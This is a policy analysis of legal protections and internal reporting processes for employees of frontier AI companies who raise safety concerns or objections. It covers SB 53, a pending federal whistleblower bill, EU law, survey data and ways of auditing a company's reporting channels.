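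When an employee resigns publicly, the company should say in its reply which criticisms it accepts, what it will change and by when, and why it rejects the rest. Altman began his reply to Leike well by admitting that Leike had a point, but he gave no figure for computing power and no deadline. Anthropic could have answered Coxon by saying what would make it stop training a model even if its competitors carried on. If the evidence includes trade secrets or private information about other employees, a company may not be able to answer fully, but it can say so and ask an outside evaluator to check the claim.

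The company should also give every departing employee a letter stating what they may say. The letter could confirm that they may criticise the company and show the letter to anyone, and that they will keep their vested equity whatever they say. They would still have to protect trade secrets and personal information. Someone planning to publish an essay could send a draft to a named lawyer, who would have five working days to identify specific secrets and could not object to anything else. In some severance deals, the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other, and OpenAI's 2024 release of former staff from non-disparagement terms did not cover these mutual agreements. A company that keeps such terms can exempt safety concerns from them, as Anthropic has promised to do.

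## What the law protects

California and the European Union protect some AI company employees who report dangers or broken rules, and Congress is considering a federal law that would do the same. These laws offer little protection to an employee who simply thinks a lawful decision is wrong.

Suppose four people work in California for a frontier AI company with several billion dollars in annual revenue:

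- A tester on the safety team learns that the company launched a model without a biological weapons test that its published safety rules require.
- A programmer who maintains the training computers finds evidence that a new model can evade the company's control. The company has followed all its rules, which don't cover this danger.
- An analyst thinks the company should not sell its models to the armed forces.
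- A designer organises a petition among colleagues.

| Employee | US and California law now | Pending federal bill | EU law, if they worked there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester | Protects the report | Would protect it if the lapse broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed | Protects it if the lapse breaches the AI Act |
| Programmer | May not protect the report | Would probably protect it | Protects it if ignoring the danger breaches the AI Act |
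| Analyst | Gives little protection | Would add almost nothing | Gives little protection |
| Designer | Protects a petition about working conditions, but often not one about products | Would add nothing | Leaves petitions to national law |

### A broken safety rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, which makes their own safety rules on these risks legally binding. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.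 The tester's company has probably broken the law by skipping the test.

SB 53 forbids the company to punish the tester for reporting this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate. The tester needs reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, but does not have to be right. The company also cannot use a contract to prevent such a report. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, so SB 53 does not protect conversations with evaluators like those at issue in OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals.

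These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing deaths after the company loses control of it. Other staff can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) explains that this section protects employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or inside the company. A recruiter who heard about the skipped test could therefore report it under this section.

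Large companies must also give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Every quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative noted that OpenAI's published policy omits the monthly updates.

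If the company dismisses the tester, the tester has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for legitimate reasons. If the tester had also emailed a confidential file to a personal account, for example, the company would need strong evidence that it dismisses people for this, such as records of earlier cases.

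A court can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other safety staff when deciding whether to do so. It can also order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. SB 53 does not list back pay or damages, but employees can also use remedies under other state laws.

From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the staff reports it has reviewed. This could give the public its first official evidence of how much employees use the law.

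### A danger that breaks no rule

SB 53 also covers some extreme dangers even when no rule has been broken. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

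The programmer's evidence might meet this standard, but evidence that a chatbot had harmed the mental health of thousands of users one at a time would not, because no single incident would be large enough.

The programmer's job is a bigger problem, because someone who maintains computers is probably not responsible for managing safety incidents. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Section 1102.5 doesn't help either, because the programmer isn't reporting a violation. The programmer might be safer working from a New York office. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, but New York's is an exception, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

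The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of this gap. It covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act, as long as they reasonably believed they were reporting one of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security failure that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, which is the kind of weakness Leopold Aschenbrenner says he warned OpenAI's board about
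- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up under that law. But if the programmer reports the danger on the day of discovering it, the company's lawyers could argue that the bill does not protect the report, because the company has not yet had time to respond and so has not failed to. Congress could avoid this argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

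Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found other gaps in the federal bill, including a lack of protection for evaluators hired to test models and for employees who report violations of state AI law. The tester might therefore still depend on SB 53 after the bill passed.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Someone on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. The bill does not mention equity, which can be worth more than a researcher's salary, so courts might have to decide whether lost shares count. Companies could not use contracts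 to remove these rights or to force employees into private arbitration first.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with support from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate sent it to the committee that handles labour. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that needs no recorded vote but any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that the bill was still pending.

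There appears to have been no vote since. The House version had not yet reached the stage at which a committee debates and amends a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). As of 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress passes neither version before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

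### Reporting inside the company first

Employees who report suspected violations only to their employer can lose some legal protection. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, did not protect him from retaliation because he had not reported his suspicions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

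This matters to AI staff because a company that misleads investors about its safety tests may break securities law. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI employees can sometimes use Dodd-Frank in such cases. If the tester's company had told investors that it ran the missing test, the tester would need to report this to the SEC before any retaliation to be sure of Dodd-Frank's protection.

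The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does protect purely internal reports of shareholder fraud at companies with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet. But employees normally have only 180 days to file a complaint, and they recover their lost pay once instead of twice. Staff who go to the SEC may simply want stronger protection, so a company that wants to hear about problems first should not assume they are disloyal. SB 53 and the federal AI bill avoid this problem by explicitly protecting internal reports.

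### European law

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum rules that member states put into national law. It protects workers, former workers and contractors who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to give feedback. Employees can also go straight to a public authority. They may go to the press if earlier reports led to no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to the press. If an employer penalises someone who has made a protected report, it has to prove that it had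 a good reason unrelated to the report.

The directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety or society. A programmer in Paris could therefore argue that their employer broke the law by ignoring evidence that its model can evade control. The directive does not apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London, but British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law.

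### Objecting to a military contract

The analyst has very little protection under any of these laws. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

A separate US law protects employees of defence contractors who report gross mismanagement of a contract, a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to Congress, an inspector general or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. The law might protect the analyst for reporting test results that show the model mistakes civilian aircraft for hostile drones, but it would not cover an objection based on the belief that AI companies should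 stay out of warfare. It might also protect the programmer if the company works for the Pentagon, though it has exceptions for intelligence work and may not cover every type of Pentagon agreement.

The Senate has considered a bill to protect contractors' staff from reprisals ordered by federal employees, according to the Congressional Record. The protection could matter if a Pentagon official pressed a company to remove a critic.

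California also forbids employers from controlling or punishing their employees' political activity. The analyst might have protection when campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons, but probably not when arguing with a manager about whether to sign a contract.

### Organising a petition

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. The Act probably covers the designer's petition if it asks for a right to refuse military projects or for less overtime before launches, because these are working conditions. The designer has a much weaker case if the petition asks the company to cancel a contract on moral grounds.

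In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees can campaign on wider issues that affect them as workers, such as the minimum wage, but said that some causes are too remote from their interests as employees to be protected. In 1953, it had upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Employees who organise a public petition calling a chatbot dangerous could also be lawfully dismissed.

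The Act excludes supervisors, including people who use their own judgement to assign work or discipline others. The courts have also excluded managers who make company policy. A research lead with four direct reports might therefore have no protection. The directors and vice presidents who signed the April 2026 letter to Google's chief executive probably had none under this Act.

Giving staff real power over company decisions could also change their legal status. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court decided that professors who largely controlled academic policy were managers, and so were not protected by the National Labor Relations Act. AI researchers with binding votes on launches might lose protection for the same reason, though asking for their views should not have this effect. The Act also restricts employers from running staff bodies that deal with management on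 pay or working conditions. A company can set up a staff panel to discuss contracts and products, but should take legal advice before letting the panel negotiate a right to refuse work.

### Whether the law should protect disagreement

Whistleblower laws protect reports of danger or wrongdoing, but seldom protect disagreement with a lawful business decision. Labour law protects some disagreements, mainly when employees act together over their working conditions.

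There is a good case for protecting disagreement as well as reports of danger, because employees often can't tell which one they are voicing. For example, an analyst might say that a military contract has weak limits before anyone has tested what could go wrong. LawAI quotes the Right to Warn letter's similar argument that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks "are not yet regulated". Protecting disagreement would also give staff less reason to present their objections as safety reports.

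Connecticut already has a broader law. It prohibits even private employers from disciplining staff for speech that the constitution would protect against government punishment, unless the speech substantially interferes with their work or their relationship with the employer. That exception may allow a company to dismiss many of its internal critics, but the law shows that a state can protect speech without requiring employees to prove a danger or a violation.

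The main objection is that a company needs people who will carry out its decisions. If the head of government sales thinks the company should never sell to governments, the company should be free to appoint someone else. Courts would also have to decide whether a manager punished an employee for disagreeing or for doing the work badly. If every objection could lead to a lawsuit, managers might stop asking for objections. Broader protection for disclosures could also expose trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes this trade-off as central to these laws.

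These arguments against legal protection are strongest for public criticism and refusals to work, and much weaker for written objections filed inside the company with people who are already allowed to see the information. With that protection, the analyst could object to the military contract without risking dismissal for doing so. The company could still sign the contract, move the analyst to another project, and dismiss them if they leaked its terms.

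Some employees might file an objection just to make themselves harder to dismiss. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the employee prove that the objection was the main reason for the dismissal. SB 53 instead puts most of the burden of proof on the company.

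## Judging whether a company's process works

Judging a company's process requires looking at how it handled particular decisions, because staff can be afraid to use a good published reporting policy, and managers can take every objection seriously even where the policy is poor. A director can demand the files, and an auditor can read whatever the company has agreed to show. Employees know what happened to their own objections and perhaps to those of a few colleagues. Outsiders mostly have to rely on company statements, court records and leaks.

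### What to ask for

The person judging the process should pick about five recent decisions, such as two contracts, two launches and a policy change. If the company picks them, it will choose the ones on which it consulted staff best. At least one should be a decision that nobody seems to have opposed, because a lack of objections may also need explaining.

Anyone judging the process should first establish when the company asked its staff and when it committed itself. In the hypothetical border-agency case, the email to staff would not show an earlier promise to sign, so a director should also ask for the correspondence with the agency.

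Comparing the draft contract with the signed one shows what changed after staff commented. But a company can fake a concession by putting a bad clause in the draft that it always meant to drop. It can also have good reasons to change nothing, since the objections may have been wrong, though that explanation is less likely if five consultations in a row lead to no changes.

Dissents should be on file with dated replies. A timely reply can still be useless, and the file may leave out objections made only in conversation. The simplest check is to ask a few dissenters whether the record states their view correctly and whether the reply answered it.

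The company should also report how many concerns staff raised and how many it closed. "Closed" can mean that the company fixed the problem, explained why it disagreed, or stopped replying, and a company can achieve a high closure rate by quickly rejecting every concern. It is better to ask for a separate count of each kind of closure, and for the number of concerns the company answered before it made the relevant decision.

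A final check is to compare how people who raised concerns have fared a year later with how colleagues in similar jobs have fared. If three out of ten have left when the usual rate is one in ten, that is worrying, but chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about 7% of the time. People who object may also have been unhappy already, or have better offers elsewhere. Retaliation can be hard to spot in staff records. One insider told AIWI, the non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The comparison should therefore include who got computing power and interesting projects, as well as who left.

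### Why the number of reports misleads

A company may receive few reports because little is going wrong, because staff are afraid, or because managers solve most problems before anyone needs a formal channel. Many reports can mean that the company is in trouble or that its staff trust it. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive but warns that a low number isn't necessarily good.

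AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, so this doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines. The study covers ordinary corporate misconduct, and disputes about AI safety may follow a different pattern.

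Counts of formal reports miss many objections. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, researchers at several companies discussed his warnings in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A company could have received no formal reports that week even though much of its research staff was discussing the warnings.

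### Two invented companies

All the numbers in this example are invented. Alder and Birch are frontier AI companies with 2,000 employees each. At the end of the year, each company sends its staff an anonymous survey.

| | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety reports during the year | 12 | 60 |
| Anonymous reports | 9 (75%) | 12 (20%) |
| Staff who answered the survey | 800 (40%) | 1,400 (70%) |
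| Respondents who had a concern worth reporting | 120 (15%) | 84 (6%) |
| Respondents who could raise a concern without fear | 360 (45%) | 1,120 (80%) |

Birch received five times as many reports as Alder, but it may not have five times as many problems. The first reason to doubt it is that most of the people who reported anything at Alder did so anonymously.

The survey suggests the opposite. If the people who didn't answer resemble those who did, about 300 people at Alder had a concern and only 12 of them (4%) reported it. At Birch, about 120 people had a concern and 60 of them (50%) reported it. Alder probably has more problems than Birch and hears about far fewer of them.

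This assumes that each person filed one report, and that staff who didn't answer the survey were as likely to have concerns as those who did. The second assumption is doubtful, because people who are afraid to report a concern may also distrust a survey. But the conclusion holds even if that assumption is quite wrong. If none of Alder's 1,200 non-respondents had a concern, its reporting rate would still be only 10%. Birch's rate would fall below that only if more than 516 of its 600 non-respondents had concerns.

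The anonymous share is weaker evidence. If three more people at Alder had given their names, it would have dropped from 75% to 50%. Alder may also have advertised its hotline better, and Birch's staff may avoid theirs because they don't believe it is anonymous.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, last published in July 2026, has three indicators on whistleblowing. The first measures how much of a company's policy is public, and the second scores the policy's quality. The third covers the company's record, including retaliation cases, restrictive contracts, leaks and resignations over safety.

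The 29 features behind the quality score fall into five categories. These are the scores out of 10 for the five companies that did best:

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
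| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means very little. The institute averages the five category scores, so each of the four AI-specific features counts twice as much as each of the eight features about channels. If all 29 features counted equally, Anthropic and Google would each score 5.9 and OpenAI 5.8.

In the row on checks, all nine companies scored 0 for tracking outcomes, for outside certification, and for watching for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. Meta's score of 2 in this row comes entirely from its training programme. The institute gives 0 when it finds no information, so some companies may do these things privately. But outsiders can't currently get the figures they would need to tell a company like Alder from one like Birch.

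Some of the scores are based on a 16-question survey about whistleblowing, most of it multiple choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered it in 2026, and Google DeepMind reported no changes since its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute. On independence, all four companies chose the most favourable answer, which was that their investigators can examine senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. The answers are self-reported, and the institute published them without an audit.

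A company can score lower because it publishes its policy. When asked about staff who go to outsiders, including journalists, OpenAI and Google both answered that they fully protect them. OpenAI, which publishes its policy, added that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. It scored 5 for protecting disclosures to the media, while Google, whose policy isn't public, scored 10.

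A company's answers can also change quickly. In summer 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that investigations needed management's approval and that staff could not report anonymously. By that winter, xAI said that investigators could act independently and that staff could report anonymously. It also no longer listed safety concerns among the subjects its policy covered. xAI may have rewritten the policy, or a different person may have filled in the form.

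Assessors can reach very different results from a company's documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture", citing two sentences in its safety framework that promise anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. The Future of Life Institute looked for many more features and gave xAI's policy 1.0 out of 10. Neither score measures whether an engineer at xAI would dare to report anything.

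The third indicator comes closest to that question. Meta scored 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, but it also obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute concluded that Meta's conduct undermined its reasonable policy scores.

A list of known cases can also mislead in the other direction. Google's entry includes a sales employee who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. A tribunal later dismissed all three of her claims. The entry also includes a DeepMind AI engineer who says Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, a claim Google disputes. Companies that settle such disputes privately may have shorter lists. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June,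 four months before OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers.

### Surveys of AI staff

The Future of Life Institute's standard for a healthy culture includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No frontier AI company appears to have published such a survey. The standard also needs a minimum response rate. In the invented example, Birch passes because 80% of respondents agree, but if everyone who didn't respond disagreed, only 56% of all staff would agree.

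*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

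These reasons are plausible, but applying the 82% to OpenAI or Anthropic would require knowing how many people answered, the response rate, and where respondents worked. The question was also so broad that it would cover both an employee who let an exaggerated sales claim pass and one who said nothing about a dangerous test result.

AIWI's interviews also suggested that staff knew little about the companies' channels and distrusted them. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, the training could discourage staff from reporting concerns.

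AIWI and Coventry University are running what may be a better survey. It asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta whether they know how to raise concerns, what stops them, and how their companies assess what they report. The two organizations do not appear to have published results yet.

The survey is anonymous and lets people skip any question, including where they work, so the organisers try to exclude impostors by controlling where they recruit, asking trivia only insiders would know, and looking for contradictory answers. They promise to collect no metadata but also plan to monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, and a cautious employee may notice the inconsistency. AIWI does not intend to compare companies, so the results may show how common fear is in the industry but not at which companies it is worst.

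A company could get a much better response from its staff if an outside firm ran the survey and kept the individual answers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff surveys show that an organisation can ask such questions and get an embarrassing answer.

### Signs that a consultation is for show

Staff may suspect a manager who is genuinely considering their views. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation that an investigator should rule out first.

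| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company had agreed the main terms before asking staff | The agreement was provisional | Read what it told the customer about staff review |
| Staff had two days to reply | The customer set the deadline | Ask for the customer's message, and whether anyone requested more time |
| Several consultations changed nothing | The first drafts already dealt with the main objections, or the objections were weak | Have someone independent read the drafts and a sample of objections |
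| Replies did not address the objections | A full reply would have revealed a secret | See whether anyone with permission to know the secret got a full reply |
| Management chose only supporters to read the contract | Few people had the expertise or clearance | Ask who else qualified |
| The company gave way only after press coverage | It was already renegotiating | Compare the dates of the drafts with the date of the first article |

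OpenAI's Pentagon agreement showed several of these signs. The innocent explanation for agreeing to a framework so early is that it was provisional and the safety teams could still have changed or stopped it. A director could quickly check this by comparing the framework with the signed agreement and asking the safety teams what they had requested, but outsiders have neither document.

A single warning sign proves little, because almost every rushed decision shows at least one. An investigator should worry more if the same sign keeps appearing when there was no rush, or if the company can't produce the document that would support the innocent explanation.

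### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't see whether a chief executive read the objections with an open mind, and a director can only infer it. Outsiders also can't see the concerns that staff never raised, the warnings that managers acted on quietly, or the quality of the objections the company rejected. That quality matters a lot, because a company that rejects 90% of objections may be stubborn or may have received many bad ones.

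Dismissals are especially hard to judge. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove OpenAI retaliated against Ryan Beiermeister, who opposed adult mode. OpenAI would find it equally hard to prove it didn't without disclosing a confidential file.

Leaks give outsiders some information about whether a company's process works. AIWI counted six insiders who had raised concerns under their own names, and found more anonymous cases than that in a single year. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, finds that almost all tried an official channel before approaching the press. A rise in leaks is therefore a reason to examine the internal channel. But few leaks don't show that the channel works, because staff may be frightened or security may be good.

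Outsiders can still ask a company for the dates and counts described above and report which ones it refuses to give. Job applicants are better placed than most to get answers, since a company competing for a researcher has a reason to respond. Applicants could also ask to speak to an employee who objected to a launch, was overruled, and stayed.

### Published statistics

Publishing whistleblowing statistics is the easiest outside check, since a company that already tracks its reports could prepare an annual page in a few days. The Future of Life Institute lists Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that publish these statistics, and AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies did so. No major AI company publishes them. The annual reports that California's attorney general must produce from 2027 will not cover concerns that stay inside a company.

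Companies may object to publishing the number of formal reports because journalists will treat every report as a scandal, which would punish companies whose staff speak up. Managers might then discourage formal reports to keep the number down. Publishing staff survey results alongside the number would help, because readers could see whether reports were low while fear of speaking up was high. The statistics also depend on honest record-keeping, since a company can make its figures look good by closing concerns without answering them.

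### An outside audit of the channel

An auditor can check the statistics against the files. They could, for example, read twenty randomly chosen cases, compare the dates of replies and decisions, and interview some of the people who reported. With the board's permission, they could also send a test report through the hotline to see how long an answer takes. AIWI recommends recurring audits and offers to help companies find an auditor free of charge.

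Confidentiality is the most serious objection to an audit. Staff may have reported on the understanding that only an investigator would read their names, and the files may describe unreleased models. The company can remove names and ask people for permission before any interview, though in a small team the details may still identify people. The audit would also cost money and take busy investigators' time. The auditor depends on the company for future work, so the board should choose the auditor and publish at least the audit's conclusions.

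Frontier AI companies have accepted outside checks in principle. In September 2026, Greg Brockman signed a White House accord for OpenAI that includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that under such voluntary arrangements, a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. An evaluator who tests models also may not look at how the company handled staff objections. A company that wants credit for its process would have to include a review of its staff reporting channel in the auditor's contract.

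### An independent ombudsman

An ombudsman is someone outside management whom staff can consult in confidence and who can ask the company for an explanation. Unlike an audit, which is a review of old cases, an ombudsman can help while a launch or contract is still undecided. An ombudsman would be most useful to an employee whose concern is about a senior executive.

In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored 10 for an "ombudsperson channel", which the Future of Life Institute defines as a reporting channel run by an outside provider. A provider that only forwards messages to the compliance department would qualify, so a score of 10 doesn't mean that the provider will take up an employee's case.

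Executives fear that strong channels for staff objections will make their companies unmanageable or give staff an excuse to release trade secrets, according to Transformer. An ombudsman bound by the same confidentiality rules as employees would reduce the risk to trade secrets, because a worried researcher could show someone the evidence without sending it to a journalist. Limiting the ombudsman to recommendations makes the fear of unmanageability less of a problem, but an ombudsman with no power to delay anything may hear objections without changing the outcome.

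The cost of the service depends on who can use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that extending whistleblower protection to contractors and third parties improves accountability but may require additional channels and legal arrangements. A company with billions in revenue can afford these, while a smaller developer might share an ombudsman with other companies, as long as each company trusts the ombudsman with its confidential information.

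Expertise is harder to find, because few people can judge both a test of a model's biological weapons risk and a complaint about a manager, and many of those who can judge the test work for the company or a competitor. The ombudsman would need a short list of technical reviewers whom the company has already cleared, so that finding one doesn't use up the two weeks before a launch.
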